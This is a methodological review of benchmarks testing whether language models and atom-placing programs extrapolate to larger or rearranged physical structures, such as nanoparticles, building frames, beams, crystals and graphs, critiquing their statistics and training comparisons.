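Leaving out unreadable answers, as *SCALAR* does, is common. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) also scores only readable answers, which number from 554 to 626 depending on the model, so the models are scored on slightly different sets of questions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves such answers out on the grounds that they come from faults in the models, such as self-contradiction or endless repetition, rather than in the grading program, but that seems a better reason to count them as wrong than to leave them out.

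Calculating a result under opposite assumptions about the missing answers, as in the table, shows whether they could change the conclusion. *AMEL* (2026) does this for a test in which 7% of 84,088 answers were unreadable and the share varied between conditions. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), about 6% were unreadable. Because so few were missing, counting them as positive, as negative or not at all changed the error rate by less than 0.02 for five of seven models.

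### Results for individual crystals

For each property and each number of examples, Polat and colleagues show the three crystals with the best results and the three with the worst. Without examples, the gap between the ID and OOD radii in nearest-neighbour distance is typically less than 3% for the best crystals. For LiCaH₃, a compound of lithium, calcium and hydrogen, errors are over 30% higher outside the range. For MoS₂, the sign reverses, which apparently means the predictions are too high on one side of the boundary and too low on the other.

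Volume can't explain these gaps, because the nearest-neighbour distance hardly depends on the radius.

Density errors vary most between crystals. They shift sharply for KTiH₃ and MgGeH₃, even though these crystals' distance and volume errors remain stable, and for KTiH₃ they exceed 50% even with three examples. Some of this variation may come from the particles' geometry. If a model gives the bulk density for a 10 Å particle, its answer will be about 22% too low for an average crystal in *SCALAR*, but 44% too low for the invented 4 Å crystal. The same mistake could therefore put one crystal among those with the lowest errors and another among those with the highest.

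Another possible explanation is that some materials are rare in the training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that language models improve mostly on facts that appear often in their training text. KTiH₃ is presumably rare there, but MoS₂ is a widely used lubricant, so rarity is unlikely to explain the result for MoS₂.

Showing only the extremes also exaggerates the differences. The two tasks have 273 and 910 questions, both multiples of 91, which suggests that the collection has 91 crystals. Each model would then have answered an average of three questions per crystal in the first task, and results from such small samples vary a lot. If no crystal were truly harder outside the range, but chance gave the measured gaps a standard deviation of 12%, the largest of 91 gaps would still be about 30% on average, and about 18 would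 be smaller than 3%. Those figures look much like the published results for LiCaH₃ and the best crystals.

KTiH₃ has large density errors both with no examples and with three examples, which is some evidence of a real weakness. If the rankings were random, the two lists of the three worst crystals would share at least one crystal about one time in ten. However, the models presumably answered questions about the same particles both times, so one unusual particle could have caused both results. Publishing the errors for all the crystals, with the number of questions for each, would help show whether the weakness is real.

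### When better models do worse on most of a test

The models in *SCALAR* rank in almost the same order inside and outside the training range. Researchers have found this agreement in many other tests and have often taken it as a sign that models rarely rely on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the agreement can disappear when the test set is divided into subsets.

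They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several collections of images or text, and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. Their program, OODSelect, then searches for a subset s of a chosen size S on which high ID accuracy goes with low OOD accuracy:

$$\min_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(s)\big) \quad \text{with } |s| = S$$

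Across models, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs from a new location, it was 0.89 over all 6,122 images but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000.

The overall result of a test can be the opposite of the result on most of its images. Suppose model A has higher ID accuracy than model B. On 77% of the OOD images, A gets 60% right and B gets 65%. On the other 23%, A gets 90% right and B gets 50%. A leads by 67% to 62% overall, even though B is more accurate on the larger group.

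These subsets varied widely in size. In a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 6% of the test images. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of averaging, but changed this to "can be" in the published version.

The researchers also tested models that can classify images from written descriptions without training on the collection. For these models, the correlation stayed between 0.62 and 1.00, even on the selected subsets. The researchers don't consider this evidence of robustness, because neither the ID nor the OOD images came from a known training set. The test questions for the language models in *SCALAR* don't come from a known training set either. Ten models are also far too few for a search like this, which could easily find a few dozen questions that reverse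 the models' ranking by luck.

### Could a bad group be due to chance?

If a test is divided into enough groups, some group will score poorly by chance. With 20 independent groups and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different at the usual 5% threshold. Comparing 91 crystals on three properties with three kinds of prompt makes 819 comparisons, and about 41 of them would pass that threshold by chance.

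To address this objection, Salaudeen and colleagues used separate sets of models to select the images and to calculate the final correlations. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so neither small samples nor general difficulty explains the reversal. The reversal also persisted when the selecting and testing models had different designs, though the strength of the correlation changed.

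The simplest protection is to choose the groups before looking at the results. In a test of size, the natural groups are the individual radii, or the particles below, within and above the training range. If an examiner notices a weak group only afterwards, they can use new questions to check whether the weakness is real.

Each group also needs enough questions. With 38 answers and an accuracy of about 60%, the margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, an examiner needs about 290 questions in each group.

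A *paired test* can work with fewer, because it compares the same crystals at both sizes. Suppose a model answers one question about each of 91 crystals at 27 Å and another at 29 Å. It gets 60 crystals right at both sizes, 11 wrong at both, 15 right only at 27 Å and 5 right only at 29 Å. Only the last 20 crystals show a difference, and if size had no effect, they would split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then occur by chance about 4% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 8%.

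The examiner also has to correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by that number. The 4% result would pass the 5% threshold if it were the only planned comparison, but with four comparisons the threshold falls to 1.25% and the result would not pass.

In another experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist sorted 643 hip fractures by type. A program detected 98.1% of all the fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones, missing about four of them. The researchers report a p-value below 1% for this difference. A Bonferroni correction for the nine types they list would set the threshold at 0.56%, and the published figure doesn't show whether the difference meets it.

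A weakness that persists when the tasks are resampled may still be limited to one benchmark. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) examined a program that predicts early whether an AI agent will complete a coding task. By criteria fixed in advance, the program's confidence wasn't broadly less reliable for some agents than for others. But two combinations of agent and prediction type had errors that remained when Cao resampled the tasks or split them in half. Neither error was confirmed on a second benchmark, where one combination didn't meet the criterion and the other produced no cases to judge.

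### What a report should show

The most useful addition to an average is a curve showing the error at every size tested, with the number of questions behind each point. Readers can then distinguish a sudden drop in accuracy at the edge of the training range from a steady decline that began well inside it. RADII already includes curves of this kind. If a table has room for only a few figures, it should give sizes below and above the range separate columns.

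Relative and absolute error should be reported together, because either can mislead on its own. A ratio of OOD to ID error should also be reported with the raw errors. In RADII, the program DiffCSP has an average ID error of 3,386 Å, more than 50 times the width of the largest particle. Yet it has the best ratio of OOD to ID error, 0.87, which looks like an improvement outside the training range.

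Researchers should also name the worst group, give its size and margin of error, and state whether they chose the groups in advance. They should report results for all crystals, not only the extremes.

Finally, readers need to know what share of questions got no readable answer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the share of readable answers for each model, task and style of prompt, and warns against judging a model by its score alone if it seldom gives a readable answer. A test of size should also give this share for each radius. *SCALAR* gives only one figure for each combination of model and number of examples, so a reader can't tell whether Grok's 16 readable answers were about small particles or large ones.

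## Models trained on small structures and tested on changed ones

Li and colleagues trained their own models on frames of three or four stories and tested them on frames of five or six. Their test can therefore show what a model carries over from small structures to larger ones, which *SCALAR* can't. Other researchers have trained and tested models in the same way on beams, crystals and networks, changing the arrangement of the structure as well as its size.

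### What the training answers teach

*OraclePhys* trains four more copies of Qwen3-8B besides the three that learn full rankings, the largest drift or a pass/fail verdict. One learns only which story governs, one learns the drift of every story, and one learns the drift of a single chosen story. The last is a placebo trained on rankings that the researchers shuffled at random, so it practises the answer format without any physics. All seven copies read exactly the same descriptions, and their training examples differ only in the question and answer that follow.

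Every copy then ranks the stories of 150 taller frames. An answer is correct if it lists the governing story first, and unreadable answers count as wrong. Guessing would score 18%. The last column shows results for a harder version, in which the researchers strengthen the governing story and the model must find the new governing story from the revised description.

| Training answer | Taller frames, no examples | Taller frames, two examples | After strengthening, two examples |
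|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 86% | 74% | 74% |
| Governing story only | 85% | 75% | 69% |
| Drift of every story | 52% | 64% | 39% |
| Drift of one chosen story | 56% | 56% | 36% |
| Largest drift | 56% | 50% | 47% |
| Pass or fail | 15% | 32% | 18% |
| Shuffled ranking (placebo) | 24% | 37% | 11% |
| No training | 25% | 30% | 16% |

Training on full rankings raises accuracy from 25% to 86%. The placebo leaves it at 24%, so practice in writing rankings doesn't explain the gain. On the five-story frame described earlier, whose true order is 5, 3, 2, 4, 1, the ranking-trained copy gets the whole order right. The untrained model and the copy trained on the largest drift both put story 3 first, apparently because it has the lightest columns. The pass/fail copy lists the stories from 1 to 5.

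The differences seem to depend on whether the label identifies the weakest story. Li and colleagues explain them by how much of the answer each label exposes, but that can't be the whole explanation. Naming the governing story works as well as giving the full ranking, although naming one story out of four carries at most 2 bits of information and a full order of four carries up to 4.6. Giving the largest drift, a number that can easily carry more than 2 bits, works much worse.

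### Missing knowledge or an unfamiliar format

The copies trained on drift values or pass/fail answers had never written a ranking before the test, so they might have learned which story drifts most but still fail to answer in the required format. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with two solved examples at the start of each prompt. The examples show the format but teach little physics, since they raise the untrained model's accuracy only from 25% to 30%.

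With the examples, the pass/fail copy rises from 15% to 32%, about the same as the untrained model. Its first score was low because of the format, but even with the format familiar, it shows no sign of being able to find the governing story. The copy trained on the largest drift still scores higher than the untrained model, 50% against 30%. This partial gain may be particular to Qwen. In a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the largest-drift copy scored 25% and the untrained model 19%, while the ranking-trained copy scored 84%.

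With the control, the ranking-trained copy drops from 86% to 74%, presumably because its training prompts contained no examples. This shrinks its lead over the largest-drift copy from 30 points to 24, which is still large.

A copy that fails to rank the stories may still have learned something about taller frames. The copy trained on pass/fail questions answers them correctly for 79% of the test frames, compared with 38% for the untrained model. The copy trained on every story's drift predicts values that are typically off by 29%, but the story with the largest predicted drift is the governing one in 89% of frames.

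### The case for extrapolation in size

The ranking-trained copy mostly succeeded on taller frames, even though it had never had to rank more than four stories. The result also holds when the researchers reword the test descriptions, with an accuracy of 85%. This is good evidence that the model can extrapolate in size, at least over one or two extra stories.

Accuracy is 82% on the 80 tallest test frames. If those frames are among the 150, as the paper indicates, accuracy on the other 70 is about 90%. With so few frames, this drop could be due to chance, and random guessing would also be less accurate on six stories than on five.

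The main objection is that the ordinary test frames are rather predictable. They follow common design practice, so their columns mostly get lighter towards the top, and any damage is in isolated places. A program that only counts the words in a description finds the governing story 63% of the time. A language model could do well on taller frames by learning such regularities instead of comparing force with stiffness.

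Li and colleagues built a hardened test to deal with this. It varies the columns at random from story to story, combines up to four kinds of weakness in one frame, and uses four distributions of load over the height. The word-counting program's score falls to 26% and the ranking-trained copy's to 66%, so the copy's lead grows from 23 points to 40. This makes it hard to attribute the result to wording alone.

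Both tests use frames of five and six stories, so size doesn't explain the drop from 86% to 66%. The hardened frames are arranged differently from the training frames, and more of them are close calls. In about a third of the hardened frames, the two largest drifts are within 10% of each other. When the researchers trained the copy further on hardened frames of three or four stories, its accuracy on the taller hardened frames rose to about 75%. The last doubling of the number of ordinary training frames had added only 2 points on this test. Varying the arrangement of small frames therefore helped with tall frames more than adding ordinary ones did.

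### From frames to heat conduction

The same study includes a second set of problems, about heat flowing through a plate. Rows of the plate replace stories, cells that conduct well replace braces, and the model ranks the rows by peak temperature. A copy of the model trained on these problems puts the hottest row first in 89% of test cases. The copy trained on frames does so in 13%, below the 19% expected from guessing, although it still writes its rankings in the correct format.

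So training on frames didn't produce a general ability to find the extreme row of a structure. But the failure is weak evidence against extrapolation in size, because a correct rule for frames wouldn't solve the heat problems. In the simplest case, a story's drift is the force it carries divided by its stiffness, and the temperature difference across a row is the heat flow divided by the row's conductance. Temperature is the sum of such differences, so it corresponds to a floor's total displacement rather than its drift. To solve the heat problems, a model would have to apply the analogy and account for this change of quantity without a single example.

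### Rising reward without better answers

All the copies so far learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates written answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers of its own, a program scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. Li and colleagues use a method called GRPO, which compares the score of each answer, $r_i$, with the average of the g answers to the same question:

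$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g} r_j, \qquad r = 0.6\cdot\frac{\rho+1}{2} + 0.4\,c$$

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the model's order and the true one, and c is 1 if the governing story is right and 0 otherwise. For the five-story frame, the answer 3, 5, 2, 4, 1 has a rank correlation of 0.9 but the wrong governing story, so it scores 0.57. An answer that the program can't parse scores −0.5.

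The researchers trained the ranking-trained copy this way on small hardened frames. Its average reward rose from 0.80 to 0.93, and the share of training answers with the right governing story rose from 74% to 88%. Accuracy on the taller hardened frames rose by about one point. In a second run from the same starting copy, with 50 answers per question, reward rose from 0.62 to 0.69 on a pool of harder questions, and accuracy on taller frames again moved by about one point.

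Memorising individual frames is unlikely to explain the first run, because its settings imply that the model was trained on each frame at most once. One possibility is that the model got better at small frames but the improvement didn't carry over to tall ones. Another possibility, unrelated to size, is that training and testing select answers differently. During training, the program scores answers sampled at random from the model's likely answers, whereas the test uses only the most likely one. If the probability of the right ranking for a frame rises from 70% to 95%, the average reward goes up, but the test answer doesn't change because the right ranking was already the most likely.

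Some evidence supports this second explanation. In the first round of reinforcement training, the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of answers fell from 0.122 to 0.049, so the answers were becoming more alike. Testing the model on unseen three- and four-story frames, using only its most likely answer, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Training reward can rise without an improvement in test accuracy even when the test problems are no larger than the training problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while its accuracy on other problems stayed near 72%. *CircuitLens* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and later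 accuracy over a set of runs. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the runs used different selections of problems, and models earn less reward on harder problems however much they learn from them.

### Matching the recipe

Supervised training at first looked clearly better than reinforcement training. On 1,800 new hardened questions, which also covered frames after one or two changes, the starting copy scored 62.2%. Further supervised training raised this to 71.6%, but reinforcement training raised it only to 62.9%.

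However, these two runs differed in more than the method. The *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, was 100 times higher in the supervised run. The supervised run also took more steps, about 940 against 600, and went through its examples twice. The researchers therefore ran both methods again from the same copy for 600 steps at equal learning rates, using each question once.

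| Learning rate | Supervised | Reinforcement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.8 |
| 0.00001 | 66.6% | 64.0% | 2.6 |
| 0.00003 | 67.2% | 57.1% | 10.1 |
| 0.0001 | 66.2% | 43.4% | 22.8 |

At the lowest learning rate, which the original reinforcement run used, neither method changes the model much. At ten times that rate, the supervised and reinforcement runs are 2.6 points apart, compared with 8.7 originally. Li and colleagues attribute 5.0 of the original 8.7 points to the supervised run's larger budget and 1.1 to the reinforcement run's low learning rate. By this account, those two differences explain about 70% of the gap, and the training method explains the remaining 2.6 points.

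This conclusion depends on the learning rate used for the comparison. Above 0.00001, the gap is wider than it was before matching, because reinforcement training damages the model and its answers start running to the length limit. Even at 0.00001, the two models differ on the ordinary tall frames, where the supervised model scores 88% and the reinforcement model 72%, compared with 89% for the starting copy. Each matched result also comes from a single run, and reinforcement training uses 16 sampled answers per question, while supervised training uses one written answer.

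Another control shows that scores contain enough information to learn from. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each hardened question from the ranking-trained copy, kept the best of those with a reward of at least 0.9, and trained the copy to imitate them. It then reached 71.0%, almost as high as with training on answers from the finite-element program.

The lowest learning rate was still high enough for the model to learn something. After the supervised round, the model found the new governing story in 68% of hardened frames when the prompt described the altered frame, but in 53% when the prompt gave the original frame and an instruction such as "add braces to story 3". Reinforcement training on such instructions closed this gap at the lowest rate. The model already got about half of these questions right, so training had plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

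Other researchers usually report the opposite ranking, with reinforcement learning generalising better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes this as the prevailing view and notes that the conditions behind it vary considerably. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning did better when it used eight attempts at each problem and supervised training had only one correct solution per problem. When both methods had the same number of attempts, about 138,000, supervised training generalised about as well. The method that appears better differs between the two studies, but in both, most of its advantage disappears when the training budgets are comparable.

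### Beams with more loads or moved supports

Hage and Buehler (2026), in *BeamPERL*, apply reinforcement learning to a simpler structure, a straight beam resting on two supports. The model, with 1.5 billion parameters, must calculate how hard each support pushes back. If the supports are at positions a and b and loads $P_i$ press down at positions $x_i$, the forces have to balance and the beam must not rotate, which gives

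$$R_b = \sum_i P_i\,\frac{x_i - a}{b - a}, \qquad R_a = \sum_i P_i - R_b$$

The training set contains 189 beams, each with one load and a support at each end. The first formula then reduces to $R_b = Px/L$ for a beam of length $L$. A program rewards the model for the correct pair of forces and for the correct format, and training includes no worked solutions.

The test has 24 beams. Four are arranged like the training beams, eight carry two or three loads, and twelve have one or both supports moved inwards. Hage and Buehler report a 66.7% improvement in Pass@1, the share of beams that the model solves with its first answer. This is a rise from 12.5% to 20.8%, or from 3 beams to 5. The model solved 10 beams at least once in seven attempts, up from 7, and solved 1 beam in most attempts, up from 0.

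Two extra beams are very little evidence, especially because the researchers picked the best of nine trained checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by its score on these same beams. Suppose training had changed nothing, and the model could solve only the 7 beams that the original model ever solved, each with a 3-in-7 chance on the first attempt. The best of nine checkpoints would still solve about five on average. The model did learn something, because its training reward rose from 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers describe the test as a controlled look at different kinds of beam rather than a statistical estimate.

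The number of beams solved within seven attempts increased throughout training for beams with more loads, but for beams with moved supports it peaked after 80 to 120 of the 360 training examples and then fell. Hage and Buehler conclude that the model learned a procedure for solving the training problems rather than the equations of equilibrium. This is plausible because extra loads only require the model to apply the training formula, $Px/L$, to each load and add the results, whereas the formula is usually wrong when the supports are moved. For example, on a beam of length 9 with supports at 0 and 8.1, a load of 13 at the free end produces a force of 14.4 at the nearer support and −1.4 at the other, where the beam has to be held down. The formula gives 13 and 0.

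But the failure the researchers print in detail doesn't fit this explanation. The supports are at 0.9 and 8.1, and the load of 13 is in the middle, so each support carries 6.5. The formula for end supports also gives 6.5, so a model that applied its learned procedure unchanged would have got this beam right. Instead, the final model's answer breaks down into unrelated words in several languages.

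The best checkpoint may have come early because later training damaged the model. Most of the rise in reward happened in the first 120 examples, largely as the model learned the answer format. The reward then levelled off, but the model's outputs kept moving away from those of the original model, and nothing in the training objective limited this. Scores on mathematics competitions also fell after roughly 200 examples. Answers to the problems about beams with moved supports broke the required format more often, and an answer without a readable result can't be counted as correct.

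The learning rate is an obvious possible cause of the model's trouble with moved supports. It started at 0.00002 and rose to 0.0001, the range where reinforcement training damaged the model in *OraclePhys*. The two studies use different models and rewards, so the same rate may not have the same effect. But a rerun at a lower rate would show whether the trouble comes from the physics or from unstable training.

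Size explains little of this contrast, because all 24 test beams are three times as long as the longest training beam and carry loads more than four times as large. Hage and Buehler call four of them in-distribution, although their size is well outside the training range. By the end of training, the model solved two of those four on its first attempt. The same method works for a longer beam, because only the load's position as a fraction of the length matters.

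### Unfamiliar families of crystals

In *Mat-Pref*, Leung, Kim and Park (2026) change the arrangement but not the size. Their questions name a crystal and ask which element should replace one of its atoms, for example to make the crystal as stable as possible. They trained Qwen3-8B on eight families of crystals, first with written solutions and then with GRPO, and kept three families out of the training set.

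| Test questions | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New crystals from the training families | 89 | 65.2% |
| All held-out families | 282 | 71.6% |
| NASICON | 28 | 82.1% |
| Garnet | 171 | 71.3% |
| Halide perovskite | 83 | 68.7% |

The model does slightly better on the unfamiliar families. So does Llama-3.1-8B, with 70.8% on familiar families and 73.4% on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on stability questions is nearly equal for familiar and unfamiliar families, at 71.2% and 69.9%. The whole difference comes from questions about the *band gap* (the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current), where accuracy is 47.8% on familiar families and 73.6% on unfamiliar ones.

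Leung and colleagues attribute this to the mix of elements and not to better generalisation. Metals such as aluminium and gallium, whose effect on the band gap is easier to predict, are the right answer to 27 of the 129 band-gap questions in the held-out families but to none in the familiar ones. This can't explain the whole difference, because even if the model got all 27 right, it also got 68 of the other 102 right, or 67%. A simpler explanation for the rest is that the familiar families have only 23 band-gap questions. The model got 11 of them right, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 67%.

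Unlike in the frame experiment, held-out results improved as the reward rose. GRPO raised accuracy from 55% to 80% in training and from 47.9% to 71.6% on the held-out families. After the earlier stage, the model already gave the right answer at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time, and Leung and colleagues suggest that this stage had made the right answers reachable. But eight random guesses among four options would include the right one equally often, so this figure is not evidence of what the model had learned by then.

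### Size against arrangement

These results don't support a simple rule that models handle changes in size but fail on changes in arrangement. The model in *Mat-Pref* handles new families of crystals. There were too few beams with moved supports, and the late training was too unstable, to show that models generally fail on changed arrangements.

Podstawski (2026), in *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, tests three small language models on changes in both size and arrangement. A *graph* here is a network of points, or nodes, joined by links. Podstawski fine-tuned the models on text descriptions of graphs with 20 to 30 nodes to estimate twelve properties, such as the number of triangles. The size tests use graphs of up to 150 nodes. For the arrangement tests, Podstawski fine-tuned separate copies of the models on two of three graph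 families, which differ in how a program places the links, and tested them on the third. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true values, averaged over the twelve properties.

| Model | 20–30 nodes (training range) | 30–40 nodes | 60–70 nodes | 140–150 nodes | Unfamiliar family, 20–30 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.919 | 0.806 | 0.755 | 0.888 to 0.946 |
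| Phi-4-mini | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.918 | 0.749 | 0.913 to 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.987 | 0.954 | 0.865 | 0.847 | 0.901 to 0.950 |

In this study, a large change in size lowers the correlation more than a change of family does. The hardest unfamiliar family lowers it about as much as growth to between 40 and 70 nodes, depending on the model. Some of the decline with size may come from the length of the text, since a graph of 150 nodes takes far more lines to describe than any in the training set. As with the frames, the order of the predictions stays more accurate than their values. For unfamiliar families, the predictions explain only 47% to 80% of the variation in the true values, against about 97% in the training range. Podstawski doesn't report this figure for larger graphs, because the spread of true values changes with size.

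Whether the changed feature also varied in training may predict test accuracy better than the kind of change does. The training beams came in three lengths, but their supports were always at the ends (a = 0 and b = L). The general formula $P(x-a)/(b-a)$ and the simpler $Px/L$ therefore fit every training example equally well, and a model could only arrive at the general one by using mechanics it had learned earlier. The training frames, by contrast, varied in height as well as in bracing and damage, and adding more varied frames improved the results on taller ones.

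A fairer comparison would train one model on beams of a single length with supports in several positions, and another on beams of several lengths with fixed supports. Both would then be tested on new lengths and new support positions. If the first model handled new positions as well as the second handled new lengths, the trouble in *BeamPERL* would come from the choice of training examples, not from the arrangement of supports itself.

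## Formulas, solvers and geometric networks as comparisons

A model's 20% error in a particle's density at 30 Å is poor if a textbook formula is off by 5%, but good if the formula is off by 50%. If a formula with no training range loses as much accuracy on taller frames as a trained model does, the taller frames may simply be harder. Both main benchmarks include such comparisons, which change the interpretation of several results.

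### A formula for particles

In *SCALAR*, Polat and colleagues test a simple formula that uses only the unit cell and the radius. It calculates the volume as that of a sphere, scales the number of atoms with the cube of the radius, and takes the density from the bulk crystal. The formula's error is 1.9% for nearest-neighbour distance, 14.7% for volume, 30.3% for mass and 35.3% for density.

The volume error arises almost entirely because the benchmark defines volume as that of the convex hull. Under the same hull estimate as before, the sphere's volume is too large by an average of 14% over the ten test radii.

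The hull also explains part of the density error, but it makes the bulk value only about 10% too low on average, so the rest has to come from the mass. If the formula's mass is 30% too low, the two errors compound and the density is about 37% too low, close to the published 35.3%. If the mass were 30% too high, the errors would partly cancel and leave an error of about 17%. So the formula apparently underestimates the mass of most particles.

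Some error in mass is unavoidable in small particles, because the sphere may include a whole shell of one element and just miss a shell of another. Suppose the invented 4 Å crystal had a second kind of atom in the middle of each cube. A 10 Å sphere around an atom of the first kind would contain 81 of the first kind and 56 of the second, while the formula predicts 65 of each. This effect shrinks quickly as particles get larger, so it's unlikely to produce an average error of 30%. Polat and colleagues don't explain the mass error, and a mistake in counting the atoms per cell could be part of it.

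They conclude that formulas suffice only for intensive properties, which don't depend on the amount of material. Their own figures don't fit this well, since density is intensive but has the largest error of the four properties, and volume has the second smallest even though it isn't intensive.

*SCALAR* doesn't report the language models' errors as percentages, so they can only be compared roughly with the formula. Using the sphere's volume as the hull's gives an average absolute error of about 3,080 Å³ on the in-distribution (ID) radii and 3,330 Å³ on the out-of-distribution (OOD) radii. If the accuracy score averages the three properties, the formula would score about 3.01 (ID) and 3.05 (OOD); if it reflects volume alone, the formula would score 3.49 and 3.52. Under either reading, the formula would beat seven of the ten models when the prompt contains no examples, and only GPT-5 Mini,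 Grok 4.1 Fast and o3-mini would be close to it or better. With three examples, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and o3-mini beat it under both readings, so they must be using a better method than calculating the volume of a sphere.

### A 30-line formula for frames

The formula in *OraclePhys* estimates each story's drift as the force it carries divided by its approximate stiffness:

$$\delta_s \propto \frac{V_s}{K_s}, \qquad V_s = \sum_{k \ge s} F_k$$

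Here $F_k$ is the sideways load on floor $k$, and $K_s$ combines the story's columns, joints, braces and damage. The calculation takes about 30 lines of code. Unlike the finite-element program, it ignores how neighbouring stories restrain each other.

Li and colleagues compare this formula with Claude Opus 4.8, their fully trained copy of Qwen3-8B and a graph network. The graph network receives each story's columns, braces and damage as structured data instead of text, and learns from the same distribution of frames as the Qwen3-8B copy. The table shows how often each one finds the governing story, which guessing would find about 18% of the time.

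| Method | Ordinary frames | Hardened frames | Hardened, after strengthening | Tallest hardened frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-line formula | 53% | 45% | 47% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no examples | 63% | 50% | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 32 examples | not tested | 43% | 53% | not tested |
| Graph network | 82% | 73% | 68% | 68% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 84% | 73% | 68% | 64% |

On the hardened frames, Opus leads the formula by 5 points without examples and trails it by 1 point with 32 examples. Both differences could be due to chance. The formula has the advantage of using each steel section's numerical properties, while Opus is given only a label such as "W12x53" and has to recall or estimate the section's stiffness.

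The paired results suggest that Opus's reasoning roughly matches the formula. On the ordinary frames, Opus found the governing story in all 80 cases that the formula got right, and in 15 others. On the hardened frames, it was right in 62 of the 67 cases that the formula got right, while two unrelated methods with the same scores would both be right in about 34. Some of this overlap must come from frames that are easy for any method, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning matches.

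The trained model's 23-point lead over Opus measures what training adds, because that model was trained on thousands of solved frames while Opus was shown at most 32. Li and colleagues tested only one commercial model, and only with text.

The formula is most useful for judging the effect of height, because it has no training range. On the hardened frames, the formula and the trained model both score 9 points lower on the tallest frames than on the full set, which suggests that the tallest hardened frames are harder in themselves. On the ordinary frames, the formula scores higher on the tallest frames than on the full set (62% against 53%), while the trained model scores slightly lower (80% against 84%). Each set has only 80 of the tallest frames, so the margin of error is around 10 points, and neither comparison settles whether the extra height lowers the trained model's accuracy.

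### Programs that place atoms

RADII, which Polat and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in 2026, tests programs built for geometry. Each program receives the unit cell, the radius and the exact list of atoms, and has to give every atom a position. After rotating the result to fit the true particle as well as possible, the examiner computes the root-mean-square error:

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2}$$

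Two of the five programs, DiffCSP and MatterGen, produced errors of thousands of ångströms. Polat and colleagues call the other three "well-behaved" and report that their errors rise by about 13% beyond the training radii.

Size alone accounts for nearly all of this rise. The six ID test radii average 16 Å and the four OOD radii average 18 Å, so an error that is always the same fraction of the radius would rise by 12.5%. The table compares the three programs with two ways of placing atoms that require no learning, both calculated for a uniform sphere.

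| Method | Error, ID (Å) | Error, OOD (Å) | Error ÷ average radius, ID | Error ÷ average radius, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADiT | 7.15 | 8.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| FlowMM | 11.55 | 13.08 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| CDVAE | 17.46 | 19.64 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Every atom at the centre | 12.4 | 13.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Atoms scattered at random | 17.5 | 19.7 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

CDVAE places atoms no more accurately than random scattering, and FlowMM does only slightly better than putting every atom at the same point. Only ADiT does substantially better than these two baselines, and its typical error is still almost half the radius.

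Polat and colleagues also fit a power law to the errors inside the range:

$$\log_{10}\text{RMSD} = \alpha \log_{10} N + c$$

The exponent α is between 0.334 and 0.342 for the three programs, so the error grows roughly as the cube root of the number of atoms. When extended to the out-of-distribution radii, the researchers' fits are off by 0.001 to 0.004, which is less than 1% if these are differences in the logarithm. They conclude that a program's errors at familiar sizes predict its errors at new ones.

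That claim is true but weaker than it sounds, because the cube root of the number of atoms is proportional to the radius. The fit therefore means that the error is a fixed fraction of the radius. Random scattering would give the same exponent and be just as easy to forecast. The fit shows that the error doesn't change suddenly at the edge of the training range, but it doesn't show that the programs have learned how crystals extend.

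Distances between neighbouring atoms are a better test, because they don't grow with the particle. FlowMM's average error in these distances rises from 0.55 Å inside the training range to 0.73 Å outside it, and exceeds 0.7 Å for both 29 Å and 30 Å particles. This is the clearest sign in RADII of a real decline outside the range, though the average there varied by about 0.10 Å between training runs. ADiT's error hardly changes, from 2.55 to 2.58 Å, but it is nearly as large as the 2.9 Å between neighbouring atoms in silver. ADiT therefore reproduced little local structure even inside the range, although Polat and colleagues describe its local chemistry as preserved. For all five programs, the number of neighbours around each generated atom has almost no correlation with the true number.

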